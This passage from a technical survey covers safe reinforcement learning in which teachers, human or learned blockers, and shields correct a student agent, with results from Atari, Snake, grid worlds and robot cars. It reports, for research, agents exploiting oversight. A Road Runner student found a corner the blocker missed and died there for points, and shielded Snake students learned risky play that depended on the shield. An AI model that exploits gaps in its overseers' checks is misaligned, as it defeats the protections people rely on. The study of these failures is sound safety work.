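The researchers tested the method on a real car with simulated obstacles. The student had no collisions or road departures, while a plain DAgger student had one of each. The researchers caution that they had too little data to draw firm conclusions.

The takeovers also provided a threshold that could later be used to trigger help. The student consisted of several networks, and the program recorded how much they disagreed each time the person took over. The average of the last quarter of these values became the threshold for the student's doubt. In simulation, the finished student collided about 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. The student received no help in this test, so the result describes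 its safety on its own.

### Matching the teacher while learning from reward

Pure imitation does not reward the student for outperforming its teacher. The other methods all use reward during training, and most also use a measure of how far the student's policy is from the teacher's.

*Policy distillation* supplies that measure. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the actions, which contain more information than the single action the teacher happened to take. The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*:

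$$H(\pi^{E},\pi) = -\sum_a \pi^{E}(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The distillation loss is smallest when the teacher's and student's policies agree. The original version of distillation computes this loss on the teacher's runs, so it has the same mismatch of states as cloning.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the loss on the student's own runs and add it to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

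$$\ell_k = \ell_{\text{RL}} + w_k\,H(\pi^{E},\pi)$$

The weight w_k changes during training and should end at zero, so that the student eventually learns from reward alone. The student can be larger than the teacher or have a different design, because the two networks only need to choose among the same actions.

Experiments by Schmitt and colleagues show why the weight has to fall. They trained students on 30 simulated 3D tasks, scored so that 100 is human performance. Their small teacher scored 39.7. A large student with a constant weight of 1 ended at 41.2, well below the 51.9 that a large student reached without a teacher. When the weight fell from 1 to 0 over the first 2 billion of 10 billion frames, the student reached 60.8. When it started at 2 and fell over 4 billion frames, the student reached 50.3, slightly worse than with no teacher. The scores don't measure either kind of safety.

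Distillation is also now used for language models. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains students on answers saved from the teacher's reinforcement learning run, which avoids generating new ones. Reusing the saved answers without careful selection worked less well than sampling fresh answers from the finished teacher. The tests cover mathematics and coding, not safety.

A *divergence penalty* puts the difference between the policies into the reward itself:

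$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\,D(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

D(s) measures how much the student differs from the teacher in state s, and α sets how much this matters. The penalty counts towards the return, so the student also has a reason to avoid states in which it would have to disagree with the teacher later. One choice of D is the cross-entropy with the roles reversed:

$$D(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi^{E}(a\mid s)$$

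This version penalizes the student for using actions that the teacher rarely takes, while Kickstarting's version penalizes it for neglecting actions that the teacher often takes.

Neither version measures danger. In the invented car example from the previous section, the teacher brakes with probability 0.88, coasts with 0.11 and swerves with 0.01. One student copies the teacher but moves 0.09 of the probability from braking to coasting, and another moves 0.09 from braking to swerving.

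| Student's probabilities (brake, coast, swerve) | Rise in Kickstarting's loss | Rise in the reversed version | Added accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.09 percentage points |
| 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 5.3 percentage points |

The second student has added about 59 times as much risk as the first, but its penalty has risen only a little over twice as much. The penalty depends on how rarely the teacher swerves and doesn't take into account what happens when a car swerves.

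A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. In the reversed version, the penalty for swerving is about 4.5α larger than the penalty for braking. With α = 1, the student will still swerve if its estimated reward is 6 units higher for swerving than for braking. An action that the teacher never takes would have an infinite penalty, but implementations may cap it to keep training stable.

### TGRL: setting the weight by comparison

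Researchers often choose α, the teacher's weight, by trial and error for each task. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) sets it automatically by training a second student on reward alone. If the guided student earns more than the reward-only student, the teacher is helping and α goes up; otherwise, α goes down.

They were mainly interested in teachers that have information the student lacks. In their Tiger Door maze, a corridor forks, with a goal on one side and a trap on the other, and the two swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which and walks straight to the goal. The student can't see either until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. A student that only imitates will never go to the button, because the teacher never needs it. It picks a side at random when it reaches the fork, so it finds the goal half the time.

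Writing R(π) for the guided student's expected return and R(π_R) for the reward-only student's, TGRL solves the penalised problem above subject to R(π) ≥ R(π_R). The standard technique is to add λ times the difference between the two returns to the objective. The guided student's return then appears 1 + λ times and the imitation penalty α times, so the effective weight of the teacher is:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{with}\quad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \mu\,[\,R(\pi) - R(\pi_R)\,]$$

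The step size μ controls how fast λ changes, and λ can't go below zero. Suppose α = 3, λ = 2 and μ = 0.1, so the teacher's weight is 1. If the guided student is ahead by 10, λ falls to 1 and the weight rises to 1.5. If it is behind by 10, λ rises to 3 and the weight falls to 0.75.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested TGRL on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen using only touch, with a teacher that could observe the pen's position directly. The teacher succeeded 78% of the time. Students trained with TGRL succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 54% for pure imitation and 47% for reward alone.

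The comparison has two drawbacks for safety. It is based only on reward, so if the teacher makes the student safer but slower, TGRL will reduce the teacher's influence. The reward-only student also has to collect half of the training runs by acting in the environment. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but on a real robot its accidents would count against safety during training.

The comparison also becomes uninformative if the task is so hard that the reward-only student never learns it, because even a poor guided student will then look good. The two students share a replay buffer, so the reward-only student can learn from the guided one's experience, which makes this problem less likely.

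### Jump-Start: the teacher plays the opening

In Uchendu and colleagues' method, Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, the teacher plays the first h steps of each run and the student plays the rest. When the pair performs well enough, h shrinks, until the student plays the whole run. The student's objective is the task reward, and it doesn't need to imitate the teacher.

In a task that works like a combination lock, a run has 20 steps with two choices each, and the only reward comes after 20 correct choices. A student that guesses at random succeeds about once in a million runs. If the teacher makes the first 19 choices correctly, the student has one choice left and soon gets it right. The teacher then stops after 18 choices, so the student has to learn one new choice and follow it with the one it already knows.

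Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Simple random exploration can need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a simplified form of their method needs only polynomially many if the teacher visits the states an optimal policy would visit. The teacher's actions in those states can often be wrong. A variant that picked h at random performed about as well in the end, which suggests that reaching good states matters more than the order of the lessons.

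This makes Jump-Start a borderline case. The teacher passes on starting positions and leaves the student to find its own actions, although the student can also begin as a copy of the teacher. Jump-Start counts as action-level guidance under the definitions used here because the teacher's actions replace the student's at the start. But the teacher acts for the first h steps whether or not there is any danger, and can't step in after that. If the hazards come late in the task, the student faces them without protection when it is least experienced.

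### Where danger can enter

None of these objectives has a separate term for danger, so all the methods described so far use guidance alone. Danger can still influence the student less directly.

| Route | What the student's objective contains | How danger can still influence the student |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Agreement with the teacher, later replaced by reward | The teacher's habits, then any deduction for crashes in the reward |
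| DAgger | Agreement with the teacher in the student's own states | The teacher's labels in dangerous states |
| Human-gated DAgger | Agreement with the teacher, including during takeovers | The person's judgement of when to take over |
| Kickstarting | Reward and agreement | The teacher's habits and any deduction for crashes |
| Divergence penalty, including TGRL | Reward and agreement | The same, but in TGRL the teacher's influence depends on reward |
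| Jump-Start | Reward | The states the teacher leads to, and any deduction for crashes |

Copying a teacher is an unreliable way to learn about danger. The error rate in the bounds above counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whether on an empty road or next to a drop. Competent teachers also rarely get into danger, so a student that only copies them sees few examples of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Guided Online Distillation* about recorded human driving, which contains hardly any collisions. They use a Jump-Start schedule to train a small, fast student with a large network as its teacher. Besides this guidance, they include a weighted cost in the reward to penalize violations.

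In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) account for danger when training both the teacher and the student. They first train the teacher in a simulator, where accidents are acceptable. The teacher gets no task reward, only a bonus for moving to new states, and its expected cost is limited, so it learns to explore widely within that limit. When the real task begins, the teacher collects the first runs, and the student learns to imitate the teacher while also learning the task. The training program decides when each should act, which combines both levels of guidance.

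Yang and colleagues' method weakens the pull towards the teacher as the student becomes reliably safe. TGRL adjusts a similar pull by comparing rewards, so it would weaken the teacher's influence if dangerous driving earned more reward. Yang and colleagues' method is designed to keep that influence until the student drives safely.

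## Does guidance prevent accidents while the student is learning?

Guidance usually prevents accidents during learning, at least when the teacher can override individual actions. Some students have learned video games and simulated tasks without an accident. Peng and colleagues recorded a training cost close to zero for EGPO, and a real remote-controlled car has learned to drive around obstacles within a limit on collision cost. All of these results come from training with the teacher, blocker or shield active, so they don't measure how often the student would have an accident alone.

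### A person blocks the catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train students without any accidents. A person watched a student play an Atari game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the student received a penalty. The penalty goes beyond guidance alone.

Nobody can watch a student for the millions of steps that training takes, so the person stopped after about four and a half hours. By then the program had stored the screens, the proposed actions, and the person's decisions to block or allow them. The researchers trained an image classifier, the *blocker*, on these records to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They tuned it to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms.

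Losing a life in an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. Students without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 1 per 200 without oversight |

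In Pong and Space Invaders, the students also learned to play well. The Pong blocker worked for students that weren't involved in its training, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because dying can raise the player's score. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first blocker that the researchers describe in detail kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the student learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had probably been trained on few similar examples, and it failed to prevent these deaths. The death rate climbed almost to that of a student with no oversight.

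The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. It is encouraging that so little work improved the blocker this much, but the rate is still roughly 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the penalty would be enough without blocking. These students started under human oversight, then continued without blocking but with a large penalty for each catastrophe. They caused far fewer catastrophes than students with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games, so blocking prevented accidents that the penalty alone did not.

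### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C that a blocker needs with a simple formula:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or four and a half hours.

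The total was this low only because an untrained student tries catastrophic actions all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong student had learned to avoid most of them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a student this careful would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. Training a blocker therefore takes more human time with a better student, because it rarely attempts the actions the person needs to block.

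Some dangers also take a long time to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, and the students of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find all of those ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour at a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take about two and a half years of continuous work.

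One suggestion is to ask for the person's attention only when the student approaches an unfamiliar or dangerous region. This would save a lot of time, but the program that decides when to ask must never overlook a new danger, which is nearly as hard as the blocker's own job. Another suggestion is to train the blocker with a student that seeks out catastrophes, perhaps after practising in a simulator.

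### Falling back on a cautious controller

The labour problem mostly disappears if the teacher is a program, because it can stay available throughout training. PI-SRL, an algorithm from 2012, is an early example and counts as guidance alone. It starts with a hand-made controller that is safe but performs poorly (García and Fernández, 2014, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*). The student first copies the controller by storing states together with the controller's actions. When a new state is close enough to a stored one, the student takes the stored action plus a small random change. Otherwise, the controller acts. The algorithm keeps new experience only from runs that earn nearly as much reward as the best run so far.

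In a simulated parking task, the amount of random change determined both how often the car collided and how much it improved. With little or none, the car had no collisions in 500 trials but hardly improved on its teacher. With a hundred times the largest collision-free amount, it earned the highest reward but collided 78.8 times on average, or in about one in six trials. A further tenfold increase brought more collisions and less reward. Both the gains and the collisions came from the student's faster routes, which passed closer to an obstacle that the teacher took a long way round.

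The same trade-off appeared in a simulated helicopter task. Students that explored cautiously never crashed but flew poorly, while bolder ones had some crashes but became nearly optimal.

Another parking experiment shows that this protection depends on familiar conditions. García and Fernández turned off exploration and made the steering less accurate, raising the standard deviation of its random error from 0.1 to 0.3. A student that had previously avoided every collision then hit the wall repeatedly, even though the teacher still took over in unknown states.

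A newer method looks at where an action may lead as well as whether the state is familiar. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call their method SOOPER. Its teacher is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and its trigger works like an expense account. Before each step, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

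$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

Q_c estimates the future cost if the student takes its proposed action and the teacher acts from then on. It includes an extra cost for states and actions that the program's model of the environment can't yet predict well. The student may act if Φ is below the budget d. Otherwise, the teacher takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 4, ignoring the discount. The student proposes a tight turn past a tyre, with a predicted cost of 3 plus 4 added for uncertainty. This would bring the total to 11, so the teacher takes over. After more driving, the model has improved and the amount added for uncertainty has fallen to 2. The same turn would now bring the total to 9, so the student may try it.

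Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true behaviour of the environment lies within the model's error margins and that the teacher already meets the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover a student whose teacher is unsafe.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training, even though the teacher had trained on a slightly different version of each task. The researchers generally measured cost as an average over 128 runs, so single runs could have exceeded the limit. The students also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1. This doesn't contradict the steering result for PI-SRL, because these errors have a standard deviation of about 0.14, roughly half that of the errors that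 made García and Fernández's car hit the wall.

### Real robots

Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car was fast, the program chose an action 60 times a second, and the steering and position measurements lagged slightly. The teacher came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the student met the cost limit on average throughout training and ended with about twice the teacher's reward. They repeated the experiment with a teacher trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the student again met the limit.

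The car could meet the limit and still knock a few tyres lightly, because the limit applied to a total. The amount each collision added depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added much less than a hard crash. Leaving the driving area also added to the total. This is a sensible measure of damage for a small car among tyres, but it would be a poor one for a car among pedestrians.

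Safety is often harder to judge from the results when a person can take over from the robot. In *UniIntervene++*, a person could always take over a real robot arm as a safety override while it learned five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The robot succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, 6 percentage points more than the best earlier methods. The main results report this success rate and the rate of human intervention, neither of which measures collisions or damaged parts. A low intervention rate may mean that little went wrong or that the person reacted too late.

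### Shields with an accurate model

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests accident prevention under much more favourable conditions. In its MiniGridSafe environments, a student moves around a small grid, and the software generates the shield's model directly from the environment, so the model matches the environment by construction. The shield is preemptive and normally allows only actions whose calculated risk does not exceed a threshold.

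In the first test, the student had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping towards one side. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares shielded training, at risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, with unshielded training, averaging five runs of each. Under both thresholds, the students committed few violations and soon earned high rewards, while the unshielded students kept falling into the lava.

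The other test added an opponent that patrolled the grid and tried to catch the student. Here the threshold was zero, and the shield assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the student. The shielded student learned to reach the goal while consistently avoiding capture. The unshielded student never learned an effective way to escape, and the total number of times it was caught rose steadily.

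This is strong evidence that a shield works if its model is right, but weaker evidence about a robot in a kitchen, for which somebody would have to build the model. The software also has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small environments for now.

### Recognising, reacting and recovering

An override prevents an accident only if the teacher recognises the danger, acts early enough and still has a way out. The Road Runner blocker failed to detect deaths in an unusual corner of the screen. PI-SRL's teacher took over in unfamiliar states, but when the steering was inaccurate, it took over too late or could no longer drive well enough.

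In the Atari experiments, the human supervisor had time to intervene because the researchers slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The supervisor would need to be a good player, and waiting until the ball was about to pass the paddle would usually be too late.

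A teacher can choose the right correction and still act too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a student is driving a car at 20 metres per second. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The student fails to brake for an obstacle 35 metres ahead. If the teacher is a program that reacts within 0.05 seconds, the car travels at most 1 metre before braking and stops within 26 metres. If the teacher is a person who takes 0.8 seconds to brake, the car travels 16 metres first and would need 41 metres in total, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 10 metres per second.

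A weakness in any one of these conditions limits the protection. If a teacher recognises 99% of dangers, reacts in time to 99% of those, and can recover from 99% of the ones it reacts to in time, it prevents about 97% of the accidents.

A teacher trained in a simulator can meet some of these conditions before real training starts. Yang and colleagues' guide, for example, first learns in simulation to explore within a cost limit. But the simulator has to include the dangers the student will face later.

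### Why repeated attempts matter

Even a very reliable blocker will probably let an accident through if the student keeps trying. If the blocker misses a fraction m of dangerous attempts, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident in n attempts is:

$$P = 1-(1-m)^n$$

If the blocker misses one dangerous attempt in 1,000, a student that makes 100 such attempts has a 9.5% chance of at least one accident. The chance rises to 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. To keep the chance at 1% over 1,000 attempts, the blocker could miss only about one in 100,000.

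A shield's risk threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run, so the same arithmetic applies. A shield with a 1% threshold can let a student take a 1% risk, return to safety and take the risk again. A hundred such actions also give a 63% chance of an accident. With a 0.1% threshold, the chance is 9.5%.

The formula assumes that misses happen at random, but a student rewarded for an action the blocker missed will repeat it. In Road Runner, the first death in the top right-hand corner made the next one more likely, because it earned points. Once a student has found a gap like this, the blocker's average accuracy on old data is no longer a good predictor of how many accidents will follow.

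Students may also keep attempting dangerous actions long after they have learned the task. Saunders and colleagues counted the catastrophic actions that their Pong student proposed and the blocker stopped. After mastering the game, the student still proposed about 12 per 1,000 games. The rate fell to 3 per 1,000 when the researchers stopped all further learning, and to zero when the student also always chose its most probable action. When the student always chose its most probable action but kept learning, the rate was 79 per 1,000.

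Random choice therefore explains only a small part of the problem. Saunders and colleagues blame *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training overwrites what a network has learned. The trained student's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The student would avoid the forbidden zone for a while, forget to avoid it, and need another penalty to relearn.

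The total risk of an accident stays limited if the student's dangerous attempts die out. Suppose one student makes 100 dangerous attempts every day, while another starts at 100 and halves the number each day. With a blocker that misses one attempt in 1,000, the first student has a 95% chance of an accident within 30 days. The second will never make more than about 200 attempts, so its chance of an accident never exceeds about 18%, however long it trains.

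SOOPER is designed to make the student stop these attempts. The student practises in a learned model of the environment, where a run ends as soon as the teacher would have to take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward the teacher would have earned from that point, so it earns more by finding a safe route that needs no takeover. Wendl and colleagues found that the teacher took over less often as training went on. When they removed these early endings, the students still incurred high costs in two simulated tasks, because the practice runs gave no sign of when the teacher would have stepped in.

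## Is a student trained under correction safe once the teacher is gone?

A student is usually not safe without its teacher if the teacher corrected it right up to the end of training. In a 2022 experiment with the game Snake, students that trained with a shield won fewer games without it than a student that had never had one. A student is more likely to be safe if it is penalized for needing correction, or if it keeps learning for a while after the teacher has gone, but neither method is reliable.

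### A ledge that the teacher always blocks

Suppose a student at a ledge can either walk round safely, which returns 1, or take the shortcut over the edge, which returns −100. Either choice ends the run, so each Q-learning update moves the estimate for that choice towards the return just received. Both estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is α = 0.5.

An unprotected student that tries the shortcut falls, lowers its estimate of the shortcut's value from 0 to −50, and then prefers the safe path. If a teacher always replaces the shortcut with the safe action, the student never falls during training, and what it learns about the danger depends on what the program stores.

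| Stored when the student proposes the shortcut | Estimate for the shortcut after long training | Estimate for the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| The safe action and its return of 1 | 0, as at the start | 1 |
| The shortcut and the return of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The shortcut and a penalty of −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the program stores the safe action, the student learns nothing about the shortcut. It prefers the safe action only because both estimates started at 0 and the safe action's rose to 1. If both had started at 2, the safe action's estimate would have fallen to 1 while the shortcut's stayed at 2, and the student would keep proposing the shortcut. If shortcuts earn high rewards in similar states elsewhere on the map, a neural network may well generalize from them and predict a high reward for this one too.

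If the program stores the shortcut with a return of 1, the student learns a value for the shortcut that is correct only while the teacher is there. Once the teacher is gone, nothing the student has learned favors the safe path. If it chose at random, it would earn −49.5 on average.

With this penalty, the student ranks the two actions correctly but treats a fall as a hundred times less serious than it is, which matters when it weighs risks. Suppose a third route runs along the edge and returns 2 nine times out of ten. The rest of the time the student slips, and the teacher catches it and applies the penalty of 1. The student values this route at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 and so prefers it to the safe path. Without the teacher, a slip returns −100 and the route is worth −8.2. A penalty of 100 would make the student avoid the route, but it would also heavily penalize the student for every false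 alarm.

### Without corrections, the student goes elsewhere

A student trained under correction, like one trained by behavior cloning, may reach states on its own that it did not encounter in training. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) bounds how much the two sets of states can differ.

Let d_b(s) be the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted by γ, and let d_s(s) be the share for the student alone. Writing π^E for the teacher's policy and π for the student's, their Theorem 3.2 states:

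$$\|d_b-d_s\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\,\|\pi^{E}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. β is the intervention rate, with interventions weighted more heavily where the teacher and student disagree more.

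β times the expected disagreement is the average disagreement over all steps, counting the steps the student controls as zero. Suppose the teacher controls 1% of steps and always does something there that the student would never do. The disagreement on those steps is 2, so the average is 0.02. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and the bound is 1.98. This is almost the maximum of 2, so the student alone could spend nearly all its time in states it hardly ever visited in training. If the teacher controls only 0.1% of steps, the bound is 0.198, and at most about 10% of the student's time can shift to other states.

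A student that needs correction on only 1% of steps can still be unsafe without its teacher. With this discount factor, roughly the next hundred steps matter, and one missing correction can change all of them. A car that needs a correction once every hundred steps to stay on the road won't stay there for long without the teacher.

This is a worst case, and most corrections change much less. The theorem also treats safe and dangerous states alike, and β can be low either because the student drives well or because the teacher misses its mistakes. Still, the theorem is a good reason to make interventions rare before withdrawing the teacher. Xue and colleagues conclude that reducing β should limit the drop in performance at test time, and they prove a similar relation between the returns of the behaviour policy and the student.

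### Safeguards in the environment and in the policy

When actions are continuous, a correction can also hide from the student how far its proposed action was from a safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study safeguards that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They compare making the safeguard part of the environment, so that the student experiences corrections as part of the environment's response, with making it the last layer of the student's policy, so that the training program computes how each change to the network would affect the corrected action.

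Suppose steering commands are safe up to 0.5 and the student proposes 0.8. The car steers at 0.5, as it would for 0.7 or 0.9, so all three proposals earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It is a problem because many algorithms improve a policy by moving its action in the direction that raises the estimated value, and equal rewards don't show which direction that is.

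- With the safeguard in the environment, an accurate critic gives every command above 0.5 the same value. There is no upward direction, so the proposal stays where it is.
- With the safeguard in the policy, the critic rates only executed actions, and it may correctly indicate that 0.4 would be better than 0.5. But the update multiplies this information by how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. Around 0.8 it doesn't change at all, so the result is zero.

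In both cases the student can go on proposing 0.8. If someone then removes the safeguard, the car will steer at 0.8.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements of the safeguard have the same best achievable return. They also prove that placement makes no difference for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that rates only states. Placement does matter for algorithms that always choose the same action in a given state. A critic in training is never perfectly accurate, so its estimates may still slope in a useful direction when the safeguard is in the environment, whereas the zero gradient is exact when the safeguard is in the policy.

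The experiments support this. Markgraf and colleagues trained students to balance a pendulum, stabilise a small drone, manage a building's energy use and steer past obstacles. With TD3, an algorithm of the kind affected by where the safeguard is placed, students performed about equally on the pendulum whether the safeguard was in the environment or in the policy. On the other three tasks, students did clearly better with the safeguard in the environment, and several training runs with it in the policy failed to converge.

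The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. If the penalty is the squared distance and the executed action is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 for proposing 0.8 and 0.04 for proposing 0.7, so training again pushes the student towards the safe range. A fixed penalty would be the same for both proposals and would not push the student in either direction.

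When the safeguard is in the policy, adding the penalty to the reward doesn't remove the zero gradient, so Markgraf and colleagues tested two other remedies. One adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective, which can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe range but no further. The other, which they devised, trains a second critic to predict future penalties and can move proposed actions into the interior of the range. With the better remedy for each task, students with the safeguard in the policy matched or beat students trained with a penalty and the safeguard in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

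Penalties didn't help everywhere. In the obstacle task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, they slightly hurt the performance of students trained with A2C, an algorithm from the unaffected group. Large penalties also hurt performance on the pendulum. The main results report return and the number of interventions, so they don't measure how safe a student is without help. But the results help explain why a student can practise for a long time behind a safeguard without learning to stay within the safe range by itself.

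### Snake: taking the shield away

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether students trained with a shield are safe without it in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour or by cutting off the other snake.

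While the student's snake travels towards a crossing, the shield uses a model of both snakes to calculate the risk of a collision up to 15 steps ahead for each corridor the student could take next. It blocks corridors whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every corridor's risk exceeds the threshold, it allows only the safest one.

In a first experiment with a simple student, the shielded version never lost a game to a collision during training. In a test that kept the shield in place, it won 96 of 100 games, while the one trained without a shield won 54.

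Könighofer and colleagues then trained students with neural networks, which can learn more about the game, and tested them without the shield as well. Each student trained for 270,000 steps. There were four versions:

- a student without a shield;
- a student with a shield at a 1% risk threshold;
- a student with the same shield and a penalty of −100 for every blocked action;
- a student with the same penalty and a looser shield, at a 50% threshold.

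Whenever the student reached a state where the shield blocked something, the program penalized all the blocked actions by lowering the student's estimates for them, even if the student hadn't proposed any of them. This should teach danger efficiently, since the student learns about several bad actions at once.

In the most demanding test, the reward encouraged risky play. A win was worth 100 points however the student achieved it, and an apple was worth only 10, so cutting off the other snake was a good way to score. A loss subtracted 100 points. After training, each student played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

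| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Wins lost by removing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| 1% shield and penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| 50% shield and penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four students performed almost equally well, so this test couldn't show which of them had learned to avoid collisions. With it off, the student trained without a shield was clearly the best.

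Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful snake can still lose by eating too slowly. But with the shield on, no student ever lost through a collision, so the last column roughly shows how much each student relied on the shield to avoid collisions. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions directly in 1,000 unshielded games after every 10,000 steps of training. In these counts, too, the student trained without a shield had learned best to avoid collisions.

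Luck in the test games can't explain the gaps. A student that wins about 80% of its games typically varies by about 13 wins per 1,000, and the best penalised student was 94 wins behind the unshielded one. However, the table lists only one trained policy per version, and repeating the training might make the gaps larger or smaller.

The penalty helped, but it didn't make up for the missing experience. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the student struggled to connect the penalty with the danger. An unshielded student loses points when it crashes, whereas the shield penalises actions that might lead to a crash several steps later. The fixed size of the penalty probably made this worse, because it is the same whether a corridor is slightly risky or almost certainly fatal. With a 1% threshold, a corridor with a 2% collision risk brings a penalty of 100 points, the same as losing the game,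 although the expected loss from a collision is only 2 points.

Results were somewhat better with a different reward, which gave more for apples and nothing for cutting off the other snake. With this reward and the 1% threshold, the penalty significantly reduced collisions when the student acted unaided. With the 50% threshold, the student failed to learn the safety rule, as did the shielded student with no penalty.

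The shield also changed how the students played. Under the risky reward, all three shielded students concentrated on getting in front of the other snake so that it would crash into them. This strategy is sensible with a shield, because the snake can get very close to its opponent and rely on the shield to avoid a collision. It is dangerous without the shield, which the students had come to depend on.

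### When the shield goes early

A second study from the same year seems to contradict the Snake results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) found that students kept much of their advantage after losing the shield. The study used six small grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or getting past patrolling robots, in which the student couldn't fully observe its surroundings. The shield was preemptive and relied on a model of every possible move, so it allowed no violations.

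Each student trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield throughout, some never had one, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes. For this last group, the researchers then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
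|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout and afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After learning, students whose shield was removed abruptly had about half as many violations as students that never had one. Students whose shield was phased out gradually had about 200 times fewer. Permanently shielded students had none, but that result measures the student and the shield together.

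The results differ from Snake mainly because these students kept learning without full protection. The Snake students had their shield until the end of training and played without it only in tests, from which they didn't learn. Carr and colleagues' students had up to 4,000 more episodes in which an unsafe action could have its real consequences, including large negative rewards in several of the tasks.

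The violations during learning support this explanation. The students in the sudden switch-off runs had just completed 1,000 episodes without a violation, so all 1,867 of their violations must have happened in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. They became safer later, but many had accidents before then.

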